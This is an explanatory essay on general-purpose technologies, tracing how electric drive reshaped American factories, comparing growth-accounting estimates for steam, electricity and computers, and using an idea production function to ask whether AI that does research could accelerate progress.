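# Electricity, AI and the Human Researcher: General-Purpose Technologies and Self-Improvement

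## General-purpose technologies, methods of invention and the role of researchers

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Each began with narrow uses (early steam engines pumped water out of mines, and early computers did military and scientific calculations) and took decades to spread into nearly every kind of work. Economists study these technologies because a handful of them may have driven whole eras of economic growth.

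Artificial intelligence is now often listed among general-purpose technologies. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a paper for a workshop on AI and culture, collects comparisons of generative AI (systems that produce content such as text, images and code) with the printing press, steam power and electricity. It objects that such broad analogies convey scale without identifying the properties that justify the comparison. For economic growth, an especially important property of AI systems is that they can do some research work themselves, including research on AI. Electricity reached almost every industry, but people had to invent the arc furnace and the washing machine. The number, time and ability of human researchers have always limited the pace of invention. If AI eases this limit, the history of electricity may be a poor guide to what comes next.

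### An incentive that runs both ways

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992; published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 1995). It has three criteria: many industries use the technology, it has room for continual improvement, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg call the third criterion "innovational complementarities", and most of the economics in their paper follows from it.

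Computer chips are an example of how research on a technology and research on its uses make each other more profitable. When a chipmaker fits more transistors on a chip, the price of computing falls, and a toy manufacturer that would never have considered electronics now finds it worthwhile to design a toy around a chip. The new toy adds to the demand for chips, so the chipmaker can expect to earn more from its next improvement, which will make still more uses worth inventing.

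In this loop, each firm does less research than would be best for the group, because it pays the whole cost of its research but receives only part of the gain. Part of the gain from the chipmaker's research goes to the toy manufacturer, and part of the gain from the toy manufacturer's research goes to the chipmaker. The toy manufacturer also helps every other user of chips without being paid for it, because its orders help to finance the better chip that a maker of medical scanners will buy. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg concluded that firms dealing with one another only through ordinary market purchases would innovate "too little, too late".

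A cheaper chip makes it more rewarding to look for new uses, which may draw people into the search, but the inventors have to come from outside this loop.

### Inventions that help people invent

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1925 of the invention of a method of invention, and economists adopted the phrase for any tool or technique that directly makes research more productive. The economist Zvi Griliches applied it to hybrid corn in 1957, as Evenson and Kislev (2005) recall in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution*.

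With hybrid corn, it is easy to confuse the product with the method of inventing it. A breeder inbreeds several separate lines of corn and then crosses them, and the seed from a good cross yields more than ordinary corn. The modern procedure dates from about 1918. But a hybrid that did well in one district could do badly in another, so breeders had to repeat the work for each region, and farmers in some parts of the United States could buy superior seed much earlier than farmers in others. The procedure gave breeders a way to produce new varieties, which is worth more than any one variety, but they still had to do the breeding.

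### The light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope

In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board use these ideas to compare three inventions. They wanted to know what kind of technology generative AI is, because each kind affects labour productivity (output per hour of work) over a different length of time.

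The light bulb raised productivity once. Better light let people see their work and have fewer accidents, so output per hour rose as workplaces installed bulbs, and the gain stopped growing when the market was full. Some invented numbers make the point. Suppose productivity grows by 1.5% a year anyway, and good lighting adds 2% in total, spread over ten years. Growth runs at about 1.7% a year for the decade and then drops back to 1.5%. Workers remain 2% more productive than they would otherwise have been, but the bulb contributes nothing more to growth. (The real bulb did a little better, as Baily and colleagues concede, since demand for lighting led to central power stations.)

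The dynamo, which turns mechanical motion into electricity, prompted one invention after another. Replacing a factory's belts with wires and motors saved energy and let firms rearrange the factory, which brought a separate gain. Baily and colleagues describe the result as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects. Growth can stay high for a long time this way if the core technology keeps improving and people keep finding uses for it.

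The microscope made research more productive by letting biologists make observations that no amount of time without one could have produced. Baily and colleagues list the telescope, the DNA sequencer, the scientific society and the corporate laboratory as other methods of invention. They state that the list rests on their own judgment.

General-purpose technology and method of invention are roles, and one technology can play more than one of them. Printing, the computer and the internet appear both on their list of methods of invention and on the list of general-purpose technologies that they adapt from earlier economic historians. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's definition of a general-purpose technology already overlaps with the idea of a method of invention, since it requires the core technology to make its users' research more productive. The useful distinction is whether an invention gives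 researchers more things worth discovering or makes discoveries easier to make.

### Where generative AI fits

Baily and colleagues thought that, of the three criteria for a general-purpose technology, generative AI had the weakest case on wide use, because few firms outside the large corporations had adopted it by 2025. They found it easier to identify further inventions that it had led to: chat interfaces, coding assistants built into programmers' existing tools, and software that connects AI models to robots.

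Continual improvement was the clearest mark of AI as a general-purpose technology. They sensibly counted only gains that hold the cost of inputs fixed, since a model that does better because its developer bought more chips has not become more productive. By one estimate they cite, the cost of training a model of a given size halved about every eight months through 2024. A $349 graphics chip from 2007 delivered 0.3 trillion operations per second, while a $299 chip from 2024 delivered 15.1 trillion, so the price of a unit of computation fell by a factor of nearly sixty.

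Baily and colleagues looked for ways generative AI helps researchers observe, analyse, organise and communicate, to judge whether it is also a method of invention. Generative models can fill in damaged or missing parts of an image, such as a galaxy seen through an imperfect lens, better than methods that smooth over the gap. Language models let social scientists measure attitudes in large bodies of text. Simulated copies of physical systems may replace some laboratory work. Chatbots draft grant applications and literature reviews, though Baily and colleagues leave open whether this saves time once somebody has checked the drafts.

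Their evidence that researchers actually benefit is thinner. They offer three indicators:

- Patents related to AI began to climb in 2018 and soon reached a level about 50% higher, where they have stayed since 2019.
- Scientists made up 0.9% of American employment but accounted for an estimated 6.4% of the prompts sent to Claude, the AI system of the company Anthropic. Tasks specific to scientific discovery made up only 0.9% of all prompts.
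- From 2023, about 60 public companies a quarter mentioned AI in connection with research when they discussed their earnings with investors.

None of these measures research output per researcher. The patents record research on AI, not research done with AI, and most of their rise came before ChatGPT existed. The prompts and earnings calls show use and interest. Early drafts of the paper cited a study reporting that AI greatly sped up discovery in materials science. The authors dropped it after its author's university questioned whether the work was genuine. They wrote that credible evidence on the point would be timely.

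Baily, Byrne and colleagues vary their wording in later work. In the spring 2026 version of *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, they report "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology and a method of invention, but their conclusion cites "strong evidence" that it has the potential to be both. In *Generative AI* (2026), they see clear signs of both but expect the productivity gains to take a long time. "Suggestive" seems the right word for the evidence on research. The spring version also cautions that earlier waves of computing, including older forms of AI, are already part of the recent growth trend and that their effect may be fading. Generative AI might then have to contribute a great deal just to keep growth at its current rate.

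Research agents fit this scheme awkwardly. These are AI systems meant to pose a question, run the experiments and write up the result, and Baily and colleagues class them as a method of invention that covers observation, analysis and communication at once. The early ones were unimpressive. Sakana said in 2024 that its AI Scientist could produce a publishable paper for about $15, but independent testers then found that five of its twelve proposed experiments failed because of coding errors. Unlike a microscope, though, even a poor research agent is designed to do the biologist's job. A little algebra shows why this difference might matter.

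### Ideas and the people who produce them

Labour productivity can rise simply because workers get more equipment. Economists therefore also use total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. Its growth is the part of output growth that added inputs do not explain. If output grows by 3% in a year, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%, labour productivity grows by about 2%. With the usual weights of two-thirds on labour and one-third on capital, the added inputs account for about 1.7 percentage points of the growth in output, and growth in total factor productivity accounts for the remaining 1.3.

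The economist Moses Abramovitz called this remainder "some sort of measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and the description still holds. Better technology raises it, but so do better management, a labour market that puts people in more suitable jobs, and stronger competition. With that reservation, economists often use it to stand for the stock of useful ideas, and they write the production of new ideas as an equation, the idea production function:

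dA/dt = θ · S^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is the stock of ideas, or the level of technology, and dA/dt is the flow of new ideas per unit of time.
- S is research effort. In the simplest case it is the number of researchers.
- θ (theta) is a constant for how productive research is in general, given the tools and institutions that researchers have.
- λ (lambda) gives the effect of adding researchers. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Economists usually assume something lower, because researchers duplicate one another's work.
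- β (beta) gives the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A turns the flow into a growth rate, θ · S^λ · A^(−β). If β is zero, a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate. If β is above zero, the same researchers achieve slower and slower percentage growth as A rises.

Suppose a country has a stock of 1,000 ideas and its researchers add 20 a year, so the stock grows by 2% a year. The government then doubles the number of researchers. If λ is 0.75, the flow of new ideas rises by a factor of 2^0.75, or about 1.68, to about 34 a year, and growth rises to 3.4%. If β is 1, the exponent on A is zero and the flow depends only on the number of researchers. After thirty years the stock has doubled to about 2,000, but the researchers still add 34 ideas a year, so growth has fallen to 1.7%, below its original rate. These values of λ and β are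 illustrative, but measured research effort has risen a great deal without a matching rise in growth, which suggests that β is above zero.

A country in this position has to keep adding researchers to keep growing at the same rate. It can raise the share of its people who do research, educate more of them, or wait for its population to increase. All of these are slow, and the share who do research cannot rise forever.

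### What AI might change in the equation

In the formula, the light bulb was a single addition to A. Electricity led to many additions to A, and people thought of all of them. The microscope raised θ because it helped the same researchers discover more. An AI system that helps a scientist write code or search the literature also raises θ, and to that extent it is another method of invention. But an AI system that can do a researcher's work in place of a person adds to S.

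Whether a technology raises θ or S hardly matters for the flow of ideas this year. Doubling θ doubles the flow, and so does doubling S if λ is 1. The difference matters in later years. A microscope makes existing biologists more productive, but a new biologist still takes more than twenty years to raise and train. The number of software researchers would grow with the supply of chips and the efficiency of the programs, both of which are products of research. S would then depend on A, as it did not with electricity, because better technology would supply more researchers, who would improve the technology further.

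It did have other routes, as did most important technologies. Steam engines drained the coal mines that fuelled steam engines, and drove machine tools that made better engine parts. Electric motors ran in the factories that built dynamos. For decades, engineers have designed new chips on computers that contain older ones. Technologies that help improve themselves are therefore common, and none of these set off growth that kept accelerating. The formula already allows for this kind of help in the exponent 1−β, which is positive whenever existing technology helps the next invention more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas hinders it.

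The comparison with electricity depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose AI systems improve by 10%. The improved systems add to research effort, perhaps by a lot, or perhaps by very little if people still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The added effort then produces a further improvement. If that improvement is smaller than 10%, each round adds less than the one before, and technology ends up better but not accelerating. If it is larger, progress speeds up for as long as each round's improvement exceeds the last. Which of these happens depends on the sizes of λ and β and on how much of a researcher's work AI can take over.

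## How electricity changed American factories

Electric motors first drove factory machinery in the United States in about 1883, but manufacturing productivity did not start growing rapidly until after 1919. Economists often cite this gap when a new technology seems slow to bring benefits. Replacing a steam engine with a motor was by itself a modest improvement. The larger benefits came when people rebuilt factories around motors. Economists still disagree about how much of the delay was due to this rebuilding and how much to a shortage of cheap electricity.

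### One engine and its shafts

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) draws on the engineering journals and technical meetings of the time to reconstruct the change. For most of the nineteenth century, a factory drew its power from one central source, usually a water wheel or a steam engine. The wheel or engine turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shaft to shorter countershafts, and from there to the machines. To start a machine, the operator pulled a lever that moved its belt from an idle pulley to a driving one.

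Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, whatever order the work followed. Belts carried power to the upper floors through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even if only a few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, a whole room or the entire factory stopped. Engineers estimated that turning the shafting took between a third and three-quarters of the steam engine's power.

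In 1885 Frank Sprague, a former employee of Thomas Edison, introduced the first reliable and efficient direct-current motors of more than one horsepower. Manufacturers typically put a motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms. Small workshops could save money this way because small steam engines wasted a lot of fuel. Printers and clothing makers also valued clean, steady power. Steam was usually cheaper for large factories unless they could bring in electricity from a good but distant water-power site.

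### Motors for groups of machines

In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding pointed out that wires could also distribute power inside the factory. Under his scheme, which engineers called group drive, each motor turned a short line shaft that served one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, was probably the first to use group drive on a large scale. It had 43 motors and 5,260 feet of shafting, or about 120 feet per motor.

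Group drive saved energy mainly because a department could switch off its motor when it had no work, or run late without turning the shafts in the rest of the building. Shorter shafts also reduced friction. Factories typically burned 20 to 25% less coal, but this was a weak reason to convert. Fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so even the best of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

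The change in layout was worth more. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with six wings at right angles to the main building, a shape that would have been very awkward to power by belt. Other firms brought related machines together in specialised shops. They could also move the steam plant to a separate building and close the holes for the belts, after which many paid lower fire-insurance premiums. A breakdown now stopped only one group of machines.

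Group drive was also fairly cheap to install. Machines in a group seldom all ran at full load at once, so one motor of moderate size could power them all. Group drive still had defenders in 1926, when a General Electric engineer wrote that the choice between the two electric systems depended on the factory.

### A motor for every machine

With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, usually mounted on the machine. This eliminated the shafts and the power lost in turning them, and the overall efficiency of the drive sometimes almost doubled at full load.

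Motors for unit drive cost more than those for group drive, because each had to meet the highest demand of its own machine. Suppose ten machines each need up to 5 horsepower but rarely run hard at the same time. One motor of 8 or 10 horsepower might drive them as a group, but unit drive requires ten motors totaling 50 horsepower. In practice, unit drive needed five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive. Factories recovered some of the expense by leaving out the shafting and putting up lighter buildings, whose roofs no longer had to carry it, but unit drive usually still cost somewhat more to install.

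Manufacturers chose electric drive because it improved the flow of work. They could arrange machines in the order the product needed them, so materials seldom had to move backward through the building. With the belts gone, overhead cranes could travel anywhere, workers could carry portable power tools to large workpieces, and light reached places that had been in shadow. Machines ran at a steady speed because there were no belts to slip, and a growing firm could add a department without rehanging its shafts. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times the power of the old system.

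In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on using electricity to drive machinery. He said that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. This estimate is probably generous, because it came from firms that had chosen to convert when nearly all factories still used steam or water power, and that were pleased enough with the results to describe them to a technical society.

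### Reasons for the delay

In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David (1990) used this history to argue that a major technology can take decades to raise productivity. He reported that in 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light (8% in towns and cities), and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Electricity took roughly two more decades to reach half of homes and supply half of factories' mechanical power. He wrote that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

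Electricity was expensive at first, and in many places nobody sold it. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 they bought electricity from utilities for 57% of it. Alternating current had made it economical to send power over long distances, and steam turbines made large power stations much cheaper per unit of output. Utility owners such as Samuel Insull in Chicago merged small companies so that large stations would have enough customers. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, write that factory electrification gained real momentum after 1914–1917, when the inflation-adjusted price of electricity fell substantially. They credit politics as well as engineering, because utilities had largely escaped regulation by individual towns and could build regional networks.

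David and Wright also attribute much of the delay to existing factories. A firm that had already paid for a sound building, a working steam engine and a full set of shafts had reason to replace them only if the entire cost of the new system was less than the expense of running the old one. Many firms therefore added some motors to their existing equipment and kept the old layout, which gave up most of the benefit. In *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer account of the same history, David stressed that such transitions depend on circumstances and earlier choices, so others may take more or less time than this one.

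The machines also had to change. According to Devine, toolmakers in 1901 generally did not build machine tools for direct connection to a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. A 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Even with suitable machines, factories needed someone who knew how to arrange them. From 1905, the Detroit Edison Company lent motors to manufacturers and did the engineering work for free, because a factory that only swapped its power source might gain very little.

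### The surge of the 1920s

Between 1919 and 1929, American manufacturing output rose by 64% while hours worked fell by 5% and capital grew by only 8%. The table shows this change alongside the spread of motors, using figures from Devine. The last three columns are indexed to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Share of factory drive from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital | Horsepower per unit of capital |
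|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| 1909 | about 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| 1919 | about 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 | 70.5 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 | 96.2 |

David and Wright found the same break in total factor productivity. In manufacturing, it grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Over that decade it rose by 76% in manufacturing, compared with 22% in the private economy as a whole and 14% in farming.

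The surge was also unusually broad. The economist Arnold Harberger distinguished productivity growth that works like yeast, which raises the whole loaf, from growth that works like mushrooms, which come up here and there for unrelated reasons. He thought the mushroom pattern fitted the American economy of the 1970s and 1980s. David and Wright found the yeast pattern in the 1920s, when productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of manufacturing industries. Capital per unit of output fell in 15 of 17 groups, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Output per unit of capital also tended to rise more in industries that had electrified more. Such a broad change suggests a common cause, and electric drive is a good candidate because it reduced the need for shafting and heavy buildings and kept machines running more of the time.

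David and Wright rejected a purely technological explanation. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The First World War interrupted this immigration, and legislation in the 1920s ended it. After 1920, hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher relative to general prices than they had been a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Electrification reinforced this change by making reliable employees more valuable, since a mistake could disrupt a fast, connected flow of work. Unit drive also gave individual workers more control over their machines.

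Management was changing too. Henry Ford had been open about his assembly line methods, and other firms quickly adopted them in the 1920s. The decade was good for investment, so firms could use these methods in new factories, where they could choose the layout at little extra cost.

All these changes happened in one country within about ten years, so researchers cannot separate their effects by comparing the 1920s with earlier decades. *Gains from Factory Electrification* (Damron, 2025) cites growth-accounting studies that attribute to electricity between a quarter and a half of the growth in manufacturing total factor productivity from 1919 to 1929. Growth accounting divides total national growth among possible sources without comparing electrified factories with others. Those comparisons became possible only when researchers assembled more detailed data.

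### Counties near hydroelectric plants

*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020, revised 2024) used census tables to follow 142 industries in 134 urban areas between 1890 and 1940. The data cover between a third and a half of American manufacturing in most years. Prosperous places might have electrified first, so in a simple comparison of electrified places with others, the effects of prosperity could be confused with those of electricity. The researchers therefore looked for a pattern that electricity would produce but general prosperity would not.

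Some industries, such as flour milling and iron and steel, needed a great deal of power before electricity arrived. Hydroelectric plants produced much cheaper power than most alternatives, but early power lines could not carry it far at a reasonable cost. If electricity raised productivity, the gain should have been largest in power-intensive industries near hydroelectric plants. Fiszbein and colleagues measured each industry's need for power by its horsepower per unit of output in 1890. They counted a county as near a plant if its centre lay within 70 km of one with at least 1,000 horsepower on a 1912 map.

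To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose that in counties near a hydroelectric plant, output per worker grows by 60% in flour mills and 45% in hat factories, a gap of 15 percentage points. In counties farther away, it grows by 50% in flour mills and 45% in hat factories, a gap of 5 points. The estimate is the difference between the gaps, or 10 points. A local boom that raises all industries equally does not affect the estimate, and neither does a national improvement in flour milling.

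Fiszbein and colleagues compared an industry at the 75th percentile of power needs with one at the 25th. By 1900, closeness to hydropower had raised labour productivity in the industry with higher power needs by about 4% relative to the other. The advantage reached about 11% by 1920 and lasted until 1940. They found no such difference in 1880, before factories had electricity, which makes it less likely that places near hydropower already favoured industries that needed more power.

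Firms in the favoured industries also reorganised quickly. Within ten years of electricity's arrival, they had more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations, with a smaller share of craftsmen and a larger share of less skilled production workers. Employment grew along with productivity only where firms had been small at the start.

The result for 1920 is firmer than the one for 1900, because a map from 1912 can count a county as close to hydropower before its plant had opened. When Fiszbein and colleagues used only the 44 plants listed in the 1900 census, the estimates became much noisier, though they still found gains by 1920. They had local figures on total electricity use only for 1920, so for other years they measured the benefit of being well placed to electrify.

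Their calculation of the effect per unit of electricity is harder to accept. It implies that 1% more electric horsepower per dollar of value added raised labour productivity by 1.5%, which seems large because driving the machines made up only about a twentieth of most firms' costs. The estimate of how much more electricity per dollar the favoured industries used was also imprecise.

### Cotton mills in North Carolina

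Evidence on individual factories is scarcer because the original census forms for these years no longer exist. Damron instead used annual reports from North Carolina's labour department to follow 714 cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, while the share of mills using electricity rose from 5% to 83%.

Electrified mills were about 12% more productive than the rest, but that could be partly because good managers electrified sooner. Damron therefore compared how each mill's productivity changed after it electrified with the change over the same years in mills that had not. Relative to those mills, labour productivity rose by about 10% and total factor productivity by about 9%. This method removes the effect of any advantage a mill had throughout the period, but it cannot rule out that some mills appointed better managers at the same time as they electrified.

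Damron then tested several explanations for the gain. Electrified mills had more horsepower and more spindles per worker, but these accounted for little of the improvement. The mills were no more likely to run a night shift, and the value of their products per unit of cotton did not measurably rise. By elimination, a better arrangement of machines and materials seems to be the main source, though the reports contain no floor plans to confirm this.

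Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Mills that used only electricity were about 11% more productive than mills that used none, while mills that combined electricity with steam or water showed no clear advantage. This is consistent with the old shafts limiting the benefit of the new motors. The evidence is weaker than the main comparison because it comes from comparing different mills, and those that converted completely may have been better run from the start.

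Electrification raised the wages of the best-paid men in a mill by about 4.5% and those of the best-paid women by about 3%, but did not change the lowest wages.

Damron's evidence on which factories were slow to electrify fits several older explanations. Steam-powered mills were more likely to electrify than water-powered ones, whose energy was already nearly free. In other industries, factories within 30 km of a hydroelectric plant were more likely to have electricity. Factories owned by corporations were also more likely to have it, mainly because they had more capital. New mills overwhelmingly chose electricity after 1915, years before it was equally common among established ones. Of the 19 mills that started without electricity after 1919, three had bought old factories and five were in towns where no other mill had electricity.

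### Quick gains for adopters and slow gains for the country

Productivity can rise quickly where factories electrify and still rise slowly nationwide. Between 1899 and 1919, the electric share of factory power rose from about 5% to about 53%. If the share of factories with electricity rose by the same 48 points, and each became 10% more productive as soon as it electrified, manufacturing productivity would gain about 5% over twenty years. That is roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year, too little to pick out of the national statistics. Fiszbein and colleagues found the same contrast in their data. When they ignored location and compared industries that used a lot of power with others, the benefit of electricity did not appear until 1930.

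By the same arithmetic, the spread of electric motors cannot by itself explain the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. The electric share of factory power rose by about 25 percentage points in that decade, slightly less than in the decade before. If each conversion raised a factory's productivity by 10%, this would have added about 2.5% to manufacturing productivity, which actually rose by 76%. Even at 30%, the top of Crocker's range, it would have added less than 8%.

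The gap narrows if factories that already had motors changed from group drive to unit drive in the 1920s, as Devine believed many did. If all of manufacturing had gained 20 or 30% in this way, electricity would explain roughly a third to nearly a half of the surge, which is close to what the growth-accounting studies found. Nobody collected comprehensive figures on unit drive, so the evidence for this change is indirect. Horsepower per unit of capital rose by more than a third between 1919 and 1929, as one would expect if factories were buying a separate motor for each machine. But assuming a gain that large across all of manufacturing is generous, and much of the surge probably came from the labour market, new management methods and inventions that had little to do with motors.

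Researchers also disagree about what caused the delay. Fiszbein and colleagues argue that the main barrier was expensive or unavailable electricity, and that reorganising the factory was less of an obstacle than earlier historians had thought. They add that by 1895 about 10% of manufacturing patents mentioned electricity in some form, so many of the necessary inventions existed early. Damron's results for partly electrified mills suggest that old equipment played a larger role in the delay, as David argued.

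Both could be right, because they measured different things. An industry's average productivity in a county can rise quickly when new factories open there, even if the old ones change little. In that case, access to cheap power would explain which places gained first, and old buildings and shafts would explain which factories in those places were slow to change.

### Patent citations and the definition

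By definition, a general-purpose technology must also prompt further inventions in the industries that use it, so higher factory productivity is not enough to show that electricity was one. One way to check is with patents, which cite the earlier patents they build on. Researchers can count how often later inventors cited an invention and in how many fields. Hall and Trajtenberg (2004) developed several such measures with data on three million American patents from 1967 to 1999. These included the number of citations, the growth of the patent's technical class, and generality, which is the spread of later citations across fields.

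A common way to calculate a patent's generality is to take each field's share of the later citations, square the shares, add them up and subtract the total from one. The score is 0 if all the citations come from one field and 0.8 if they come equally from five. Patents in a general-purpose technology should score high.

Moser and Nicholas (2004), in *Was electricity a general purpose technology?*, applied similar measures to patents that publicly traded companies held in the 1920s, and rejected the idea that electricity fits the definition. This is a serious objection to the standard example, but their sample limits what they can conclude. The practical direct-current motor dates from 1885 and the alternating-current motor from 1888, so company patents of the 1920s mostly record later refinements. These may well have been narrower than the inventions that made electricity useful across the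 economy. Citations also miss changes that nobody patented, which probably include new factory floor plans.

*In Defense of Electricity as a General Purpose Technology* (2007) answered Moser and Nicholas with data on Swedish industry. It used cointegration analysis, which tests whether two quantities that drift over time keep a stable long-run relationship. Electrification had a clear effect on output per unit of energy in industries that used electricity in several ways. This supports the claim that electricity mattered for productivity, but it does not directly test whether it prompted more inventions.

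Rousseau and Jovanovic (2004) compared electricity with information technology on all three parts of the definition. They found that electricity had spread more widely, while information technology had improved faster and prompted more innovation. Petralia (2018) reviewed this kind of evidence and called it inconclusive: either no technology fully meets the definition, or patents are a poor way to find one that does. The second explanation seems more likely for electricity, because much of its benefit came from rearranging factories. Still, there is much better evidence that electricity was widely used than that it made other industries more inventive.

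### The engineers and their laboratories

People made the improvements at every stage. Sprague built a practical direct-current motor. Nikola Tesla invented the alternating-current induction motor, which Westinghouse began to sell four years later. In 1893, a cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, ordered alternating-current motors from General Electric. The company's engineers had to design them specially, and the motors were reportedly at least six times as powerful as anything it had built before.

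Electrification took a lot of calculation, because people had to work out how a proposed power line would behave without electronic computers. *Perpetually Laborious Computing Electric Power Transmission Before the Electronic Computer* (2003) describes electrification as "laboriously computed" from the beginning, in contrast to the popular picture of a few inventors with sudden insights.

Electrical companies also changed how they organised research. Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, in 1876, and General Electric founded a research laboratory in Schenectady in 1900. These laboratories put inventors and trained scientists on the payroll and gave them shared equipment and a steady supply of problems from the business.

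Electric light and power helped these laboratories, but a company that wanted more researchers still had to hire them. Contact with electrical firms also did not readily turn people in other industries into inventors. *Crossover Inventions and Knowledge Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Lo and Sutthiphisal) examines late-nineteenth-century inventions that applied electrical technology in other industries, and finds that the spread of knowledge between industries had little influence on where those inventions appeared.

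In the idea production function, these changes raised the productivity of research (θ) rather than research effort (S). If anything, electricity made engineers scarcer, because someone had to design the equipment for each new use, and utilities such as Detroit Edison needed more engineers to show customers how to use it.

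## Adoption and productivity statistics for steam, electricity, computers and AI

American factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors. Economic historians have looked for similar delays with steam engines and computers, mostly using growth accounting. Their results suggest that long delays are common and that even famous technologies add less to yearly growth than people expect. The figures for AI are newer and harder to compare. Published estimates of how many firms use AI differ by more than a factor of ten, mainly because researchers counted different things.

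### How growth accounting works

Growth accounting starts from the split between added inputs and total factor productivity. To study one technology, economists also divide capital into the equipment that embodies the technology and everything else. The technology's contribution to growth in labour productivity is then the sum of these parts:

- the growth of that equipment per worker, multiplied by the share of national income that the equipment earns
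- the growth of total factor productivity in the industry that makes the equipment, multiplied by the size of that industry relative to the economy
- spillovers, which are gains that users receive without paying for them, such as the benefit of rearranging a factory around its motors

The income share serves as a weight because, in a competitive market, firms pay for equipment roughly what it adds to their output. From 1974 to 1990, the stock of computer hardware in the United States grew by 28.8% a year. Income from hardware was only about 1% of national income, so this growth added about 28.8% × 0.01, or 0.29 percentage points, to annual economic growth. A new technology almost always starts with a tiny income share, so its early contribution is small even if it spreads quickly.

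Most growth accounting studies cannot measure spillovers and leave them in the remainder. The method also gives a gross figure, which counts everything that steam engines produced as steam's contribution, even though without steam their owners would have spent the money on water wheels or something else useful. Growth accounting therefore does not measure how much faster a country grew because of a technology, which is harder to estimate.

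### Steam after James Watt

*Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) applied this method to Britain between 1760 and 1910. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but in 1830 Britain still had only 160,000 horsepower of steam, about the same as it got from water. Steam engines then made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. Water power remained cheaper for many users, and a horsepower of steam cost a typical textile mill £20.40 a year in both 1800 and 1830.

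High-pressure engines changed this, but they needed much stronger boilers, which became practical for textile mills only in the 1840s. The yearly cost of a horsepower fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Each main generation of engines, from those before Watt to the very high-pressure engines of the early twentieth century, burned about 40% as much coal as the one before it for the same power.

The table compares steam with electricity and computers. The electricity figures come from an earlier paper, Crafts (2001), *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*. They are very slightly too high because they refer to total output rather than output per worker. Only the electricity figures include an estimate of spillovers.

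| Technology and country | Period | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers, software and communications equipment, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.68 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.87 |
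| | 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Steam contributed most to productivity growth about eighty years after Watt's patent. Railways supplied about two-thirds of that contribution, and engines in mills and mines never added more than 0.14 percentage points a year. In 1870, mining and cotton textiles still used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

Spillovers would probably not make the peak earlier. Inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power, and canals served Birmingham and Manchester before the railways came. After 1850, steadier engines may have helped factories grow larger and cluster in cities, which would make the later peak higher.

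These figures suggest that steam contributed little to growth during the Industrial Revolution. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argued that the essence of that revolution was a new method of invention, not rapid short-run productivity growth. If he is right, national productivity statistics can fail to show the most important change of a period for several decades.

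### Computers and the paradox of 1987

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth had slowed just as firms were buying computers, and economists offered many explanations for this "Solow paradox". Paul David deliberately echoed Solow's remark in his line about the dynamos of 1900.

Crafts attributed half of American labour productivity growth from 1974 to 1990 to computers, software and communications equipment, which contributed 0.68 percentage points of the 1.36% annual growth. Growth was slow because other sources contributed so little. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much from computers so soon.

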